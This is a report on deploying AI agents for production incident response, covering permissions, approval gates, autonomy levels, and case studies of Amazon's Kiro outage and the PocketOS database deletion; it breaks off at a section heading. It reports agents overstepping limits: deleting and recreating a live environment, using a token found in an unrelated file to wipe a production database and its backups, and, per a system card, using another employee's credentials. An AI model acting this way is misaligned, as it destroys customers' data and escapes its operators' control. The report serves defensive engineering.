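# Common mistakes in deploying AI agents for incident management, and how they lead to loss of control over production systems

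## What AI agents do on call, and what control of production means

Incident management is the work of noticing, diagnosing and repairing failures in software that people are using. A company's production system is the live software and data its customers depend on, as opposed to the test copies engineers use to try things out. An incident is an unplanned failure or slowdown of the production system that someone must respond to. Incidents also happen at night, so engineers take turns being on call, which means answering every alert during a set period. Many companies give this work to site reliability engineers (SREs), whose job is to keep production systems working.

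Companies now give part of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It runs a query, reads the result, chooses the next query or command, and continues until it has an answer or reaches a limit. Vendors sell agents for incident work as "AI SREs". Some only look for the cause of a failure. Others also restart services, undo releases and change network routes, so their errors can damage the system they are repairing. The severity of the damage depends a good deal on how people set up the agent, above all on which passwords it has and which commands it can run without approval.

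### One alert, from detection to verification

Take an invented online shop. At 02:10 one night the share of checkout requests that fail climbs from under 1% to 9%.

The shop's monitoring software detects this from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a system emits about its behaviour. Logs are line-by-line records of events, metrics are numbers sampled over time (such as the error rate), and a trace follows one customer's request through all the services that handle it. The detection needs no AI, only a rule that an engineer wrote earlier (alert if more than 5% of checkouts fail for two minutes), which fires at 02:12. Datadog's on-call documentation describes the traditional arrangement, in which the alert becomes a page (a message to whoever is on call) and an escalation policy determines where the page goes next.

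With an agent in place, the alert also goes to software. Help Net Security (2026), in *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents*, describes how this works for AWS DevOps Agent, a product of Amazon's cloud division. The alarm notifies a messaging service, which starts a small program. The program fetches a secret key, signs the alarm with it and sends the result to the agent's web address. A credential is a password, token or role that lets its holder act on a system. This key is the first credential in the process, and it can only start an investigation.

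The agent then looks up which services checkout depends on, searches their logs and checks the deployment system for changes in the past hour. In the shop, the logs show checkout requests timing out while they wait for a database connection, and the change record shows a release at 01:58 that cut the maximum number of connections from 200 to 20. All the agent's tools so far are queries, and its read-only credential lets it list, view and search but not change anything. For a firewall problem, AWS's agent reads the firewall's logs and policies, the routing tables and the record of recent activity in the customer's account. Google runs a read-only system named AI Alert that does this first pass in about two minutes, before the alert reaches a person. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains that AI Alert queries many sources in parallel and attaches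 links to the data behind each finding.

Those links matter because an investigation produces a hypothesis. Twenty connections may be too few, or the database may have slowed down for another reason and caused the shortage. A decent hypothesis still saves time. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-written hypothesis and reported that the hypothesis alone cut the average time to mitigation by 10%.

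A mitigation is an action that reduces an incident's harm, whether or not it removes the cause. The shop could restart checkout to free the stuck connections, but they would fill up again within minutes. It could move customers to servers in another region, but that wouldn't help if those servers run the same release. A rollback, which restores the previous release, fits the evidence best, so the agent proposes one. AWS advertises mitigation plans with steps to resolve the incident, check that those steps worked and revert them. Resolve AI, a start-up that sells on-call agents, lists each proposed action's risk level, its duration and whether it can be undone. At this point the agent has only read data and written text.

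The next step is the approval gate, where an action waits until a person permits it. Microsoft gives an example in the documentation for its own agent, Azure SRE Agent. The agent reports that a service is slow because its memory is nearly full, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny. Only an administrator of the agent can press Approve. At the shop, the engineer on call wakes up, follows the links to the log lines and the 01:58 release, and approves the rollback at 02:19.

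The agent calls the deployment tool, which requires a credential with write access, and then goes back to reading. By 02:27 the shop's error rate is back under 1%. Google's acting agent, AI Operator, waits for a fixed period after a mitigation and then checks the alert. If the alert has cleared, the loop ends; if it hasn't, the agent starts a new investigation. A cleared alert doesn't prove that the rollback did no harm, because a rollback removes everything that shipped with the bad change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this can include bug fixes and security patches.

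### Reading and acting

Nearly every step in that story was investigation, which doesn't change the production system. Only the rollback did. Vendors build their controls around this distinction, and an agent without write access can't delete a database. It can still cause harm, though. An agent caught in a loop can overload a service with queries, and a confident but wrong diagnosis can lead an engineer to break something by hand.

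In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, permissions determine what the agent can access, and a separate setting, the run mode, determines whether it asks before acting. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has its own identity, with a permission level that the customer chooses. A Reader agent can view resources and logs, while a Privileged agent can also make changes. When a Reader needs to act, it asks an administrator to let it use their permissions for that one operation, then returns to its own identity.

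A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Microsoft offers write access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, which can hold everything a company runs on Azure. It recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. Scope limits the blast radius, which is everything that one action or failure can damage. If the shop's agent holds a write credential for checkout alone, it can at worst break checkout, but with a credential for the whole account it can also damage the customer database.

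In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching any trigger to Autonomous. The agent-wide setting defaults to Review, but it is only a fallback. Every incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. A team that grants write permissions and leaves that default unchanged has removed the approval step, possibly without knowing it. Even in Review mode, only operations on Azure infrastructure need approval, so the agent can still send an email or post to a chat channel without it.

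AWS uses a different design. Its agent became able to change resources on August 25, 2026, and Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested it within days. The customer registers a role that limits what the agent can do, and the ready-made role permits almost everything except managing accounts and identities. But for each action an operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that action and resource. The action goes through only if both policies allow it. Takayama deliberately deleted a firewall rule and asked the agent to restore it. The agent couldn't, because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions, although the role allowed it. It did restore a missing network route after Takayama approved the change. According to the AWS documentation Takayama quotes, the agent does not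 delete resources, even when the role permits the deletion and the operator has approved it.

### Google's levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy level is how much of detecting, investigating, approving and acting is left to it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels, each illustrated below with the shop's alert.

| Level | Division of work | The checkout alert |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitoring software raises the alert; people do the rest | The engineer searches the logs, finds the 01:58 release and rolls it back by hand |
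| L1, assisted | The agent investigates and suggests; a person decides and acts | The agent posts "the 01:58 release cut database connections", with links; the engineer types the rollback command |
| L2, partial | The agent also acts, once a person has approved | The engineer presses Approve and the agent rolls back |
| L3, high | The agent approves and carries out bounded actions by itself | The team has ruled that the agent may undo any checkout release less than an hour old; the engineer reads about it at breakfast |
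| L4, full | The agent plans several steps, watches the effect and changes course | The rollback doesn't help, so the agent reverses it, finds an overloaded database, adds capacity and watches until checkout recovers |

The white paper's prose describes L0 as entirely human-driven, while its table gives monitoring to automation even at that level. This inconsistency matters little. The paper singles out the step from L2 to L3 as critical, because at L3 a person no longer judges each action. Instead, a team has decided which kinds of action the agent may take alone, before anyone could see the incident in which that permission would apply.

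One product can operate at two levels. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, within limits that Google enforces outside the model. An agent's level also doesn't determine by itself how dangerous the agent is. An L2 agent with a credential for the whole account and a half-asleep approver can do more harm than an L3 agent that can only restart one service.

### How far deployment had gone by December 2026

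Products on sale in late 2026 covered most of this scale. At the cautious end is New Relic's agent for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. DQ Channels reports that the agent, in public preview that autumn, looks for the root cause of a failure and writes code to repair it, which engineers review and run themselves. The paging company PagerDuty launched an SRE agent called Paige. A company vice-president told ITPro, in *‘This is a massive change’*, that Paige would let teams automate repairs, and that he expects agents and humans to manage incidents together. AWS DevOps Agent became generally available in the spring, when InfoQ (2026) found many developers on Reddit asking who would be accountable for it. MarketBeat reports in *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* that AWS had replaced it with AWS Ops Agent by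 December.

In November, Resolve AI went further with Primary On-call, a product in which the agent takes the page first and wakes an engineer only if it finds that it needs one. Resolve AI claims that the agent handles up to 80% of paged alerts without escalating, and quotes an architect at Salesforce, the business-software company, who puts the figure above 70% in the first weeks of a trial. These numbers come from a vendor's press release, and "up to" describes the best result. They also count all the alerts that the agent closed, correctly or not. According to the same release, the company's own model solved 38.8% of difficult test incidents in a single investigation. The complete product runs more than one investigation, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to ask what happens to the hard alerts among the 80%. Resolve AI describes two precautions. The agent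 first works alongside the human rotation, recording the decision it would have made, and takes over only the alert rules on which its record is good. The paging system's own timeouts also stay in place as an independent backstop.

In December NeuBird, another vendor, announced a product in which an agent acts as incident commander, the person who directs the response to a large incident. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports this from an interview with the company's president. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that builds agents for operations work, thinks this leads to what it calls "no-human operations". By its account, in late 2024 people answered every ticket with an AI suggestion beside them. By 2025 agents answered low-risk requests first, and during 2026 they began to plan, test and close tickets. In September 2026 Thoughtworks decided to put all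 its triage under small specialised models that either start an automatic repair or escalate. People observe or help the system but no longer step in on individual tasks. Thoughtworks is describing its own practice and sells this transition, so its account is better evidence of what was feasible than of what was common.

Nearly all the surveys of common practice also come from vendors. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), 62% said they often rely on agents to work out why a system broke, and more than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right. The surveys differ on how far organizations let agents act on their own. In a survey by Riverbed, another monitoring company, 77% said their organization was unwilling to let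 AI make operational decisions without human approval, according to ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*. But in Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), 59.5% of 200 senior leaders said agents already ran autonomously in production at their companies.

The difference is partly due to who answered. Caylent asked only senior people at large firms, and Riverbed found technical specialists warier than leaders. It also depends on what "autonomous" covers. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) reports a survey by Ivanti, a vendor of IT management software, that asked 1,500 professionals about particular actions. 47% reported AI restarting services by itself and 46% reported it applying patches or fixes, while 55% said they would never rely on AI without human review in a high-severity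 incident. This is probably the fairest picture of 2026, with a good deal of L3 for routine repairs and human review for serious incidents.

### Control of production

In this report, control of production means that the people who operate a system can see what is changing it, decide whether a change happens, stop a change under way, and reverse it afterwards. Requiring human approval is only part of this. This definition is the report's own and does not come from a standard. It is useful because the four abilities can fail separately, and different deployment mistakes take away different ones.

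To see what is happening in production, operators need a record that identifies who or what acted. If the shop's agent rolls back the release under the engineer's own account, the log shows the engineer's name, and a colleague who joins at 02:25 will ask the engineer about something the agent did. In a survey of 228 professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 31% said their organizations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% said agents use shared accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Most of the organizations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. An agent can also mislead operators with false reports, and in Splunk's survey only 58% said they can reliably catch a model inventing an answer.

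A person can decide on a single action, as at L2, or on a class of actions in advance, as at L3, and both count as control. Clicking Approve without reading the proposal doesn't count, and Thoughtworks names this as the main risk of letting agents answer first.

To stop a change, someone needs a switch that works faster than the agent. Delta Air Lines built a gateway that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, the airline's chief architect said at an AWS conference covered by MarketBeat. However, in Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's survey about agents of all kinds, 36% of respondents cannot disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Stopping the agent also may not stop the action, because once a cloud provider has received a deletion request, it will carry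 it out even if the agent is no longer running.

Whether operators can reverse a change depends mostly on the kind of change. The shop can redeploy the release it rolled back, but it can restore a deleted database only if a backup survived the deletion.

In this report, "loss of control" means that the operators of one production system lose one or more of the four abilities, perhaps for an hour. This is much narrower than its meaning in AI safety, where it usually refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it, in the gravest versions permanently and across a whole society. The phrase as used here implies nothing about the agent's motives, since operators also lose control of production when an agent doing its best to follow instructions deletes the wrong database. The press wrote a good deal about "rogue agents" in 2026, as ITPro notes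 in *Trust and security top of mind*, but that label suggests disobedience.

The following sections cover cases with public accounts detailed enough to connect the harm to a choice about deployment. In each, an agent or other automation damaged a production system, misled the people running it or kept them from stopping it. The cases are not a random sample and do not show how often such failures occur. Few involve a dedicated on-call agent; the one Anthropic's engineers use is an exception. Such agents have had write access for only a short time, and companies seldom publish their incidents. Most of the public cases involve coding agents that were changing or repairing infrastructure, and one involves automation without AI.

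Lessons from coding agents about credentials and backups apply almost unchanged to incident-management agents, because a cloud provider treats a command the same way whichever kind of agent sends it. The lessons about diagnosis apply less well, since a coding agent rarely starts from an alert in the middle of the night. In several cases the company and the press give conflicting accounts of the same event, and this report includes both.

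## Amazon's Kiro outage: an agent with its operator's permissions

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down in one region of mainland China. Amazon says no customer asked about it. On February 19, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 for its own engineers and for sale to others.

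Kiro isn't an on-call product, but it was probably doing something close to incident response. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that in this outage and another one, engineers "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention". The lesson about permissions also applies to an AI SRE that runs with an engineer's credentials.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account that four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. Engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers and settings in which a service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

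In a reply published the next day, Amazon confirmed an interruption in December, named Cost Explorer as the only service affected, and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Both sides therefore agree that an AI tool was involved and that someone's permissions were too broad. They also agree on the location, though they describe it differently. Amazon's reply limits the event to one of AWS's 39 regions, and an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that it was one of the two in mainland China, as Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported.

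The spokesperson called the disruption brief, which is hard to reconcile with 13 hours, but gave no other figure. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon disputed other parts of the newspaper's report in detail, so its silence on the deletion suggests that it happened, but this central claim still rests on anonymous sources. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

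Amazon also disputes reports of a second outage. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* attributes the claim to three employees, who said that Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant, was involved. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published statement, it called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" "entirely false". Both replies can be true if the incident hit only an internal system, or one outside AWS, but in that case Amazon's denial is narrower than it appears. There is too little public evidence about this second event to draw a lesson from it. The outages at Amazon's online store that Fortune (2026) reported in March are separate, and a later section covers them.

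### How an agent inherits permissions

According to the Financial Times' sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. When an engineer starts a coding agent on their own computer, it gets the engineer's permissions by default, without anyone deciding that it should.

Every request to AWS must be signed with a credential. Engineers usually keep their credentials in a settings file or in environment variables (named values that any program started there can read) so that their tools can find them. A coding agent on the same computer can find them too. When the agent sends a command, AWS checks which role signed it and whether that role permits the action. Because the agent uses the engineer's role, it can do whatever the engineer can do, including things the engineer has forgotten they have permission to do.

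AWS described this risk in April 2026, four months after the outage, in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*. Developers often let agents use administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. Companies give these roles broad permissions because they expect a person to use them with judgement. AWS warns that an agent with the same role works "at machine speed without human judgment".

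AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* lists this arrangement among common mistakes because it makes the audit trail less clear and gives the agent the user's full permissions for the whole session. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent uses an administrator's permissions for only one operation at a time. Google gives its agents separate identities, as the section on AI Operator explains.

### An approval rule written for people

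The Decoder and Techzine both report that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* instead describes a feature of Kiro, which would normally need two people to approve its proposals. All three outlets are retelling the same newspaper article, so they don't corroborate each other. The requirement seems more likely to be a rule for engineers than a feature of Kiro, since Kiro's public documentation mentions only approval by the person using it.

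In its statement, Amazon doesn't mention any earlier rule, but says it added *mandatory* peer review for production access afterwards. One possible explanation is that a second approval was already normal practice, but AWS's software did not enforce it for some roles, including this engineer's. This is an inference that Amazon hasn't confirmed.

An agent can defeat a rule requiring a second approval even if nobody breaks the rule. Normally, one engineer writes a change and a colleague reads it before it reaches production, so two people have thought about it. A company may exempt a few experienced engineers from the second approval because it trusts their judgement, and then only one person has thought about the change. If an exempt engineer hands the task to an agent, the agent gets the exemption along with the engineer's credentials. It can then write the change and carry it out before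 the engineer has read it, when no person has thought about it.

Kiro's own request for approval could have been another check. Amazon says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but the product's documentation only partly supports this. Kiro's *Autopilot* page says the default mode can edit files and run commands without asking at each step, and a March 2026 copy of the page describes the same default. However, Kiro's *Privacy and security* page says that commands Kiro doesn't recognise need the user's approval in every mode, so an unfamiliar deletion command should have produced a prompt.

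Kiro users can also turn off such prompts for one exact command, a command with any arguments, or all commands. An engineer tired of approving harmless queries might turn them off for every command that starts with `aws`, AWS's command-line program, which would also let deletions run without approval. Amazon has not said which settings its engineers used in December or whether any of them saw a prompt. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineers had agreed to some changes and the agent chose a much more drastic one, so they lost control over what happened to their own service.

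### What the task needs and what the role allows

The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. Amazon hasn't published the role or the task involved in the outage, so the following example is invented.

A cost-reporting service fails because someone entered a wrong setting, and an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The task needs four actions:

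T = {read logs, read settings, change settings, restart service}

The engineer's role allows these four and five more:

R = T ∪ {create environment, delete environment, delete database, delete backups, change permissions}

An agent that inherits the role can do all nine. AWS offers two ways to cut this down. A permissions boundary is an upper limit that a security team attaches to a role. A session policy restricts temporary credentials to a particular job, as the second policy in AWS DevOps Agent does. Neither can grant anything. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines the effective permissions as the intersection of what the role grants and what the boundary allows, and a session policy narrows the result in the same way. Leaving aside rules attached to the resources themselves, with B for the boundary and S for the session policy, the agent can do

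E = R ∩ B ∩ S

AWS refuses an action by default unless it appears in all three sets, and an explicit denial in any of the policies overrides permission elsewhere.

The team first creates a separate role for agents with the same nine permissions, because a boundary on the engineer's own role would restrict the engineer too. The security team then writes a boundary that excludes deleting databases, deleting backups and changing permissions. It still allows creating and deleting environments, because other agents rebuild test environments every day. Finally, a developer writes a session policy for this repair. It should allow only the four actions in T, but the developer mistakenly includes deleting backups too.

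| Action | Task needs it | Role R | Boundary B | Session policy S | Agent can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read settings | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change settings | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Restart service | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Create environment | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Delete environment | no | yes | yes | no | no |
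| Delete database | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Delete backups | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Change permissions | no | yes | no | no | no |

The result is exactly T. The agent can't perform any of the three deletions, and it can't widen its own access by changing permissions. The boundary catches the developer's mistake about backups, but only the session policy prevents the agent from deleting the environment.

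AWS explains in its April guidance that a team that builds its own agent can attach a session policy to each operation, but a team that uses an off-the-shelf assistant, such as Kiro, can't add one to the assistant's calls. It has to choose a narrow role beforehand. Without the session policy, the agent in the example can perform all six actions in R ∩ B, including deleting the environment. To protect the live environment, the security team would have to remove the delete permission from the boundary or restrict it to test environments.

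Least privilege wouldn't have improved the agent's judgment. With only the four permitted actions, it could still have entered another wrong setting and kept the service down, although an engineer could correct a setting far more quickly than rebuild an environment. Narrow permissions also tend to widen again. AWS warns that teams add permissions each time an agent gets an access-denied error, without asking whether the agent should have attempted the action.

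The narrow role also has to be the only one the agent can use. Many coding agents can run commands in a shell, the text interface to the computer, and those commands use whatever credentials are available there. AWS's guidance describes a related gap. Companies can connect agents to AWS through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools, and can forbid deletions requested through those servers. That ban doesn't apply if the agent runs the deletion command in a shell. To block both routes, the company has to limit the underlying role.

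### "User error, not AI"

Amazon argues that the same issue could have occurred with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Much of this is right. AWS's servers check permissions the same way whether a person, a script or an agent wrote the command, so the engineer could have deleted the environment by hand with the same result. The excess permissions also existed before Kiro used them, and a narrower role would have prevented the outage. Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but one or two outages are too few to show whether they are.

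This argument shows that the outage was possible without an agent, but not that it was equally likely. An engineer can have overly broad permissions for years and never use them to delete anything important.

The comparison with "any developer tool" is the weakest part. With an ordinary tool, the engineer decides what it does. A script deletes an environment only if someone has written the deletion into it, and a colleague can find that line before the script runs. An engineer who uses an agent may supply only a goal, and the agent picks the commands as it works. AWS's own guidance tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission they give it, because reviewing its code reveals which tools it has but not which ones it will use.

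The comparison with manual action is fairer, since people do delete production systems by mistake. Still, deleting and rebuilding is an ordinary repair for a test environment, but most engineers would hesitate before doing it to a live one, and might ask a colleague even if no rule required it. Companies that grant broad permissions have long relied on this hesitation, though it is an unreliable safeguard, especially at three in the morning. An agent doesn't necessarily stop at the same point, and if it runs without intervention, no colleague has a chance to object before it acts.

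The agent's speed was probably less important here, because deleting an environment may take only a command or two. Speed matters more when an agent makes a series of changes. AWS says an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. A person types commands one at a time, so colleagues have some chance of noticing a mistake before more follow.

Amazon was also creating more opportunities for this kind of error. Its leadership wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. When an engineer with overly broad permissions started using an agent, the agent could use those permissions too, even if they had been harmless when only the engineer used them.

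If the Financial Times' sources are right about the deletion, "coincidence" is the wrong word for Kiro's part in the outage, because a different choice by the agent would have prevented it, as would a narrower role. Amazon was still right to fix the permissions, which it controls much more directly than a model's choices.

### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards" after the outage, and its published statement names one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder and Techzine report that Amazon also introduced staff training. The Decoder thinks the timing of the safeguards is hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation that the outage was simply user error. This criticism is a little unfair, because peer review is a normal remedy for human error too.

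How much the new peer review helps depends on what the colleague approves, which Amazon's wording leaves unclear. A colleague who approves each change would see "delete environment" before it runs. But if the colleague only approves an engineer's access to production for the next hour, neither of them knows which commands an agent will choose. Peer review also doesn't reduce the role's permissions, although Amazon may have done so separately. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production.

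AWS later announced a way to separate agents' permissions from those of the employees who use them. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that IAM for Agents, announced in December 2026, gives an agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, so it doesn't have to use an employee's permissions. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that these identities are still in preview and work only for agents hosted on two AWS services. They therefore don't cover an agent running on an engineer's laptop.

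For laptops, Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes recording the agent's session number instead. Several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, put this number in an environment variable whenever they start a tool. Software that issues AWS credentials can read the number and pass it to CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. This works only if agents identify themselves, which Steele considers a reasonable assumption because they generally don't try to hide. The record lets an investigator find out whether the engineer or the agent sent a deletion command, and in which session, but it doesn't prevent the deletion.

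## PocketOS: an unrestricted token and backups within its reach

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike Kiro, which had its engineer's permissions from the start, this agent used a token that nobody had given it. It wasn't on call, but it ran into a login that didn't work, as on-call agents also do.

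### Nine seconds and three days

PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud host. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

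It needed access to Railway for that, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token so that Railway's command-line program could add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent used the token to send a `volumeDelete` request for one volume to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. Railway checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume, which held the production database. This also deleted the backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

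Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup still usable was three months old, and PocketOS restored it. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

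On April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the customer had "all their data", but Crane confirmed the recovery without saying that it was complete. PocketOS most likely went about three days without its last three months of data and then got all or nearly all of it back.

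Railway hasn't said which copy it used. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, where customers manage their servers. So Crane was right that he had no recent backup he could use, but Railway may still have had the files.

Press accounts differ on other points. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes the credential mismatch as the assigned task, which would make the search for a token look more reasonable. Crane, who was there, says the agent came across the mismatch during other work. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says the agent deleted production code, but it deleted a database. Accounts that end with the three-month-old backup describe the situation on Saturday,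 before Railway recovered the rest.

### Which correction would have been enough

Four mistakes let one bad command do this much damage: the token had no useful limits, it was in a file the agent could read, Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, and the backups were deleted with the data. In each row of the table, one mistake is corrected and everything else stays as it was on April 24. The token's limits have two rows because the outcome depends on the kind of limit.

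| The only change | Does the agent delete the volume? | What PocketOS loses |
|---|---|---|
| The token works only in the production environment | Probably yes | The same as before |
| The token can only change web addresses | No | Nothing |
| The agent can't read the token | No, unless it finds another | Nothing |
| The API waits 48 hours before deleting | It only schedules the deletion | Some downtime, if someone cancels in time |
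| A daily backup exists elsewhere, under another credential | Yes | Some downtime and up to a day of data |

#### The token's scope

Crane writes that customers can't limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed but that PocketOS's token had the broadest one, which covers everything in the customer's account. Railway's documentation partly supports both. Crane is wrong about environments, since an August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens, which work in only one environment, such as staging or production. He seems right about operations, since Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens but describes no way to restrict any of them to one kind of action. OAuth, a fourth method, lets a user grant chosen permissions, but Railway intends it for outside applications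 that act on a user's behalf.

This weakens Railway's reply. PocketOS presumably used the token to manage the addresses of its live services, so the narrowest suitable token was a project token for production. Nothing in the documentation suggests that Railway would have stopped such a token from deleting a production volume. It would have protected the company's other environments and projects, but probably not the database that the agent deleted. Railway would have refused `volumeDelete` only if the token had been limited to the two actions the job needed, adding and removing an address.

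Customers had already asked for narrower tokens. In the Railway help forum thread *API token read only access*, mariocodesforfun asked about read-only tokens, and another customer later wanted them for working with AI agents. The suggested workaround was to invite a user with a limited role and use that user's token, since a token inherits its owner's access. In another thread, *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer with a failing automated job learned that it needed a broader account token. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest path gave PocketOS a token with more access than the work required, and he promised to make the choice clearer. By August 2026, Railway was telling customers to choose the narrowest token sufficient for the task.

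#### The token's location

Railway refuses requests without a valid token, so the deletion would have failed if the agent hadn't found one. PocketOS could have kept the token in a password vault that only the address-changing program could open. It could also have run the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the computer, without the file that held the token. Revoking the token between uses would also have worked.

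Any of these would have prevented the loss, provided the agent found no other credential. Companies shouldn't assume that it won't look for one. Anthropic had described this behaviour in February 2026 in the system card, or published test report, for its model Claude Opus 4.6. During internal use, an employee asked the model to submit a code change to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched an internal system, found another employee's misplaced token and used it, although it was aware whose it was. In another case, it found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, and used it to question a help bot from its user's account.

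Anthropic called such behaviour irresponsible, and a monitor that checked about a tenth of the model's coding actions found only occasional cases. The same system card says that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions. But a team that leaves tokens in files depends on the agent avoiding even occasional lapses.

#### Deletion without a delay

Railway already had a safeguard that would have saved the database. Railway's *Restore deleted volumes* (2025) announced in August that deleted volumes would remain recoverable for 48 hours. An earlier post by Abdelwahab explains that when someone deletes a volume, Railway's software marks it and schedules the actual deletion for later. The customer can cancel until then.

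Deletions through the API skipped the dashboard's confirmation step and two-day grace period. When sungkhum asked about the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, they were told that dashboard deletions already had the grace period but `volumeDelete` did not.

This is the most reliable of the four corrections because it doesn't depend on what the agent does or how many tokens it can find. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and, with this correction in place, could have cancelled it the same afternoon.

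Crane also wants a confirmation step. Asking the sender to type the volume's name wouldn't help much, because an agent can do that too, so he proposes confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. That would have stopped the deletion, but it would also stop legitimate programs that delete volumes when nobody is there to answer. Abdelwahab points out that deployment programs rely on the API acting without further confirmation. A delay lets those programs keep working, though it can confuse their owners. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't taking effect, and kept repeating them while the volumes were still in their 48-hour delay.

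Railway added the delay to the API within days and announced it on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is too strong, because the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. It also doesn't cover wiping a volume, which erases the contents but keeps the disk. On May 7, a customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), accidentally replaced a database volume. The reply in *Production Data Loss* explained that the grace period applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it.

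#### Backups that disappear with the data

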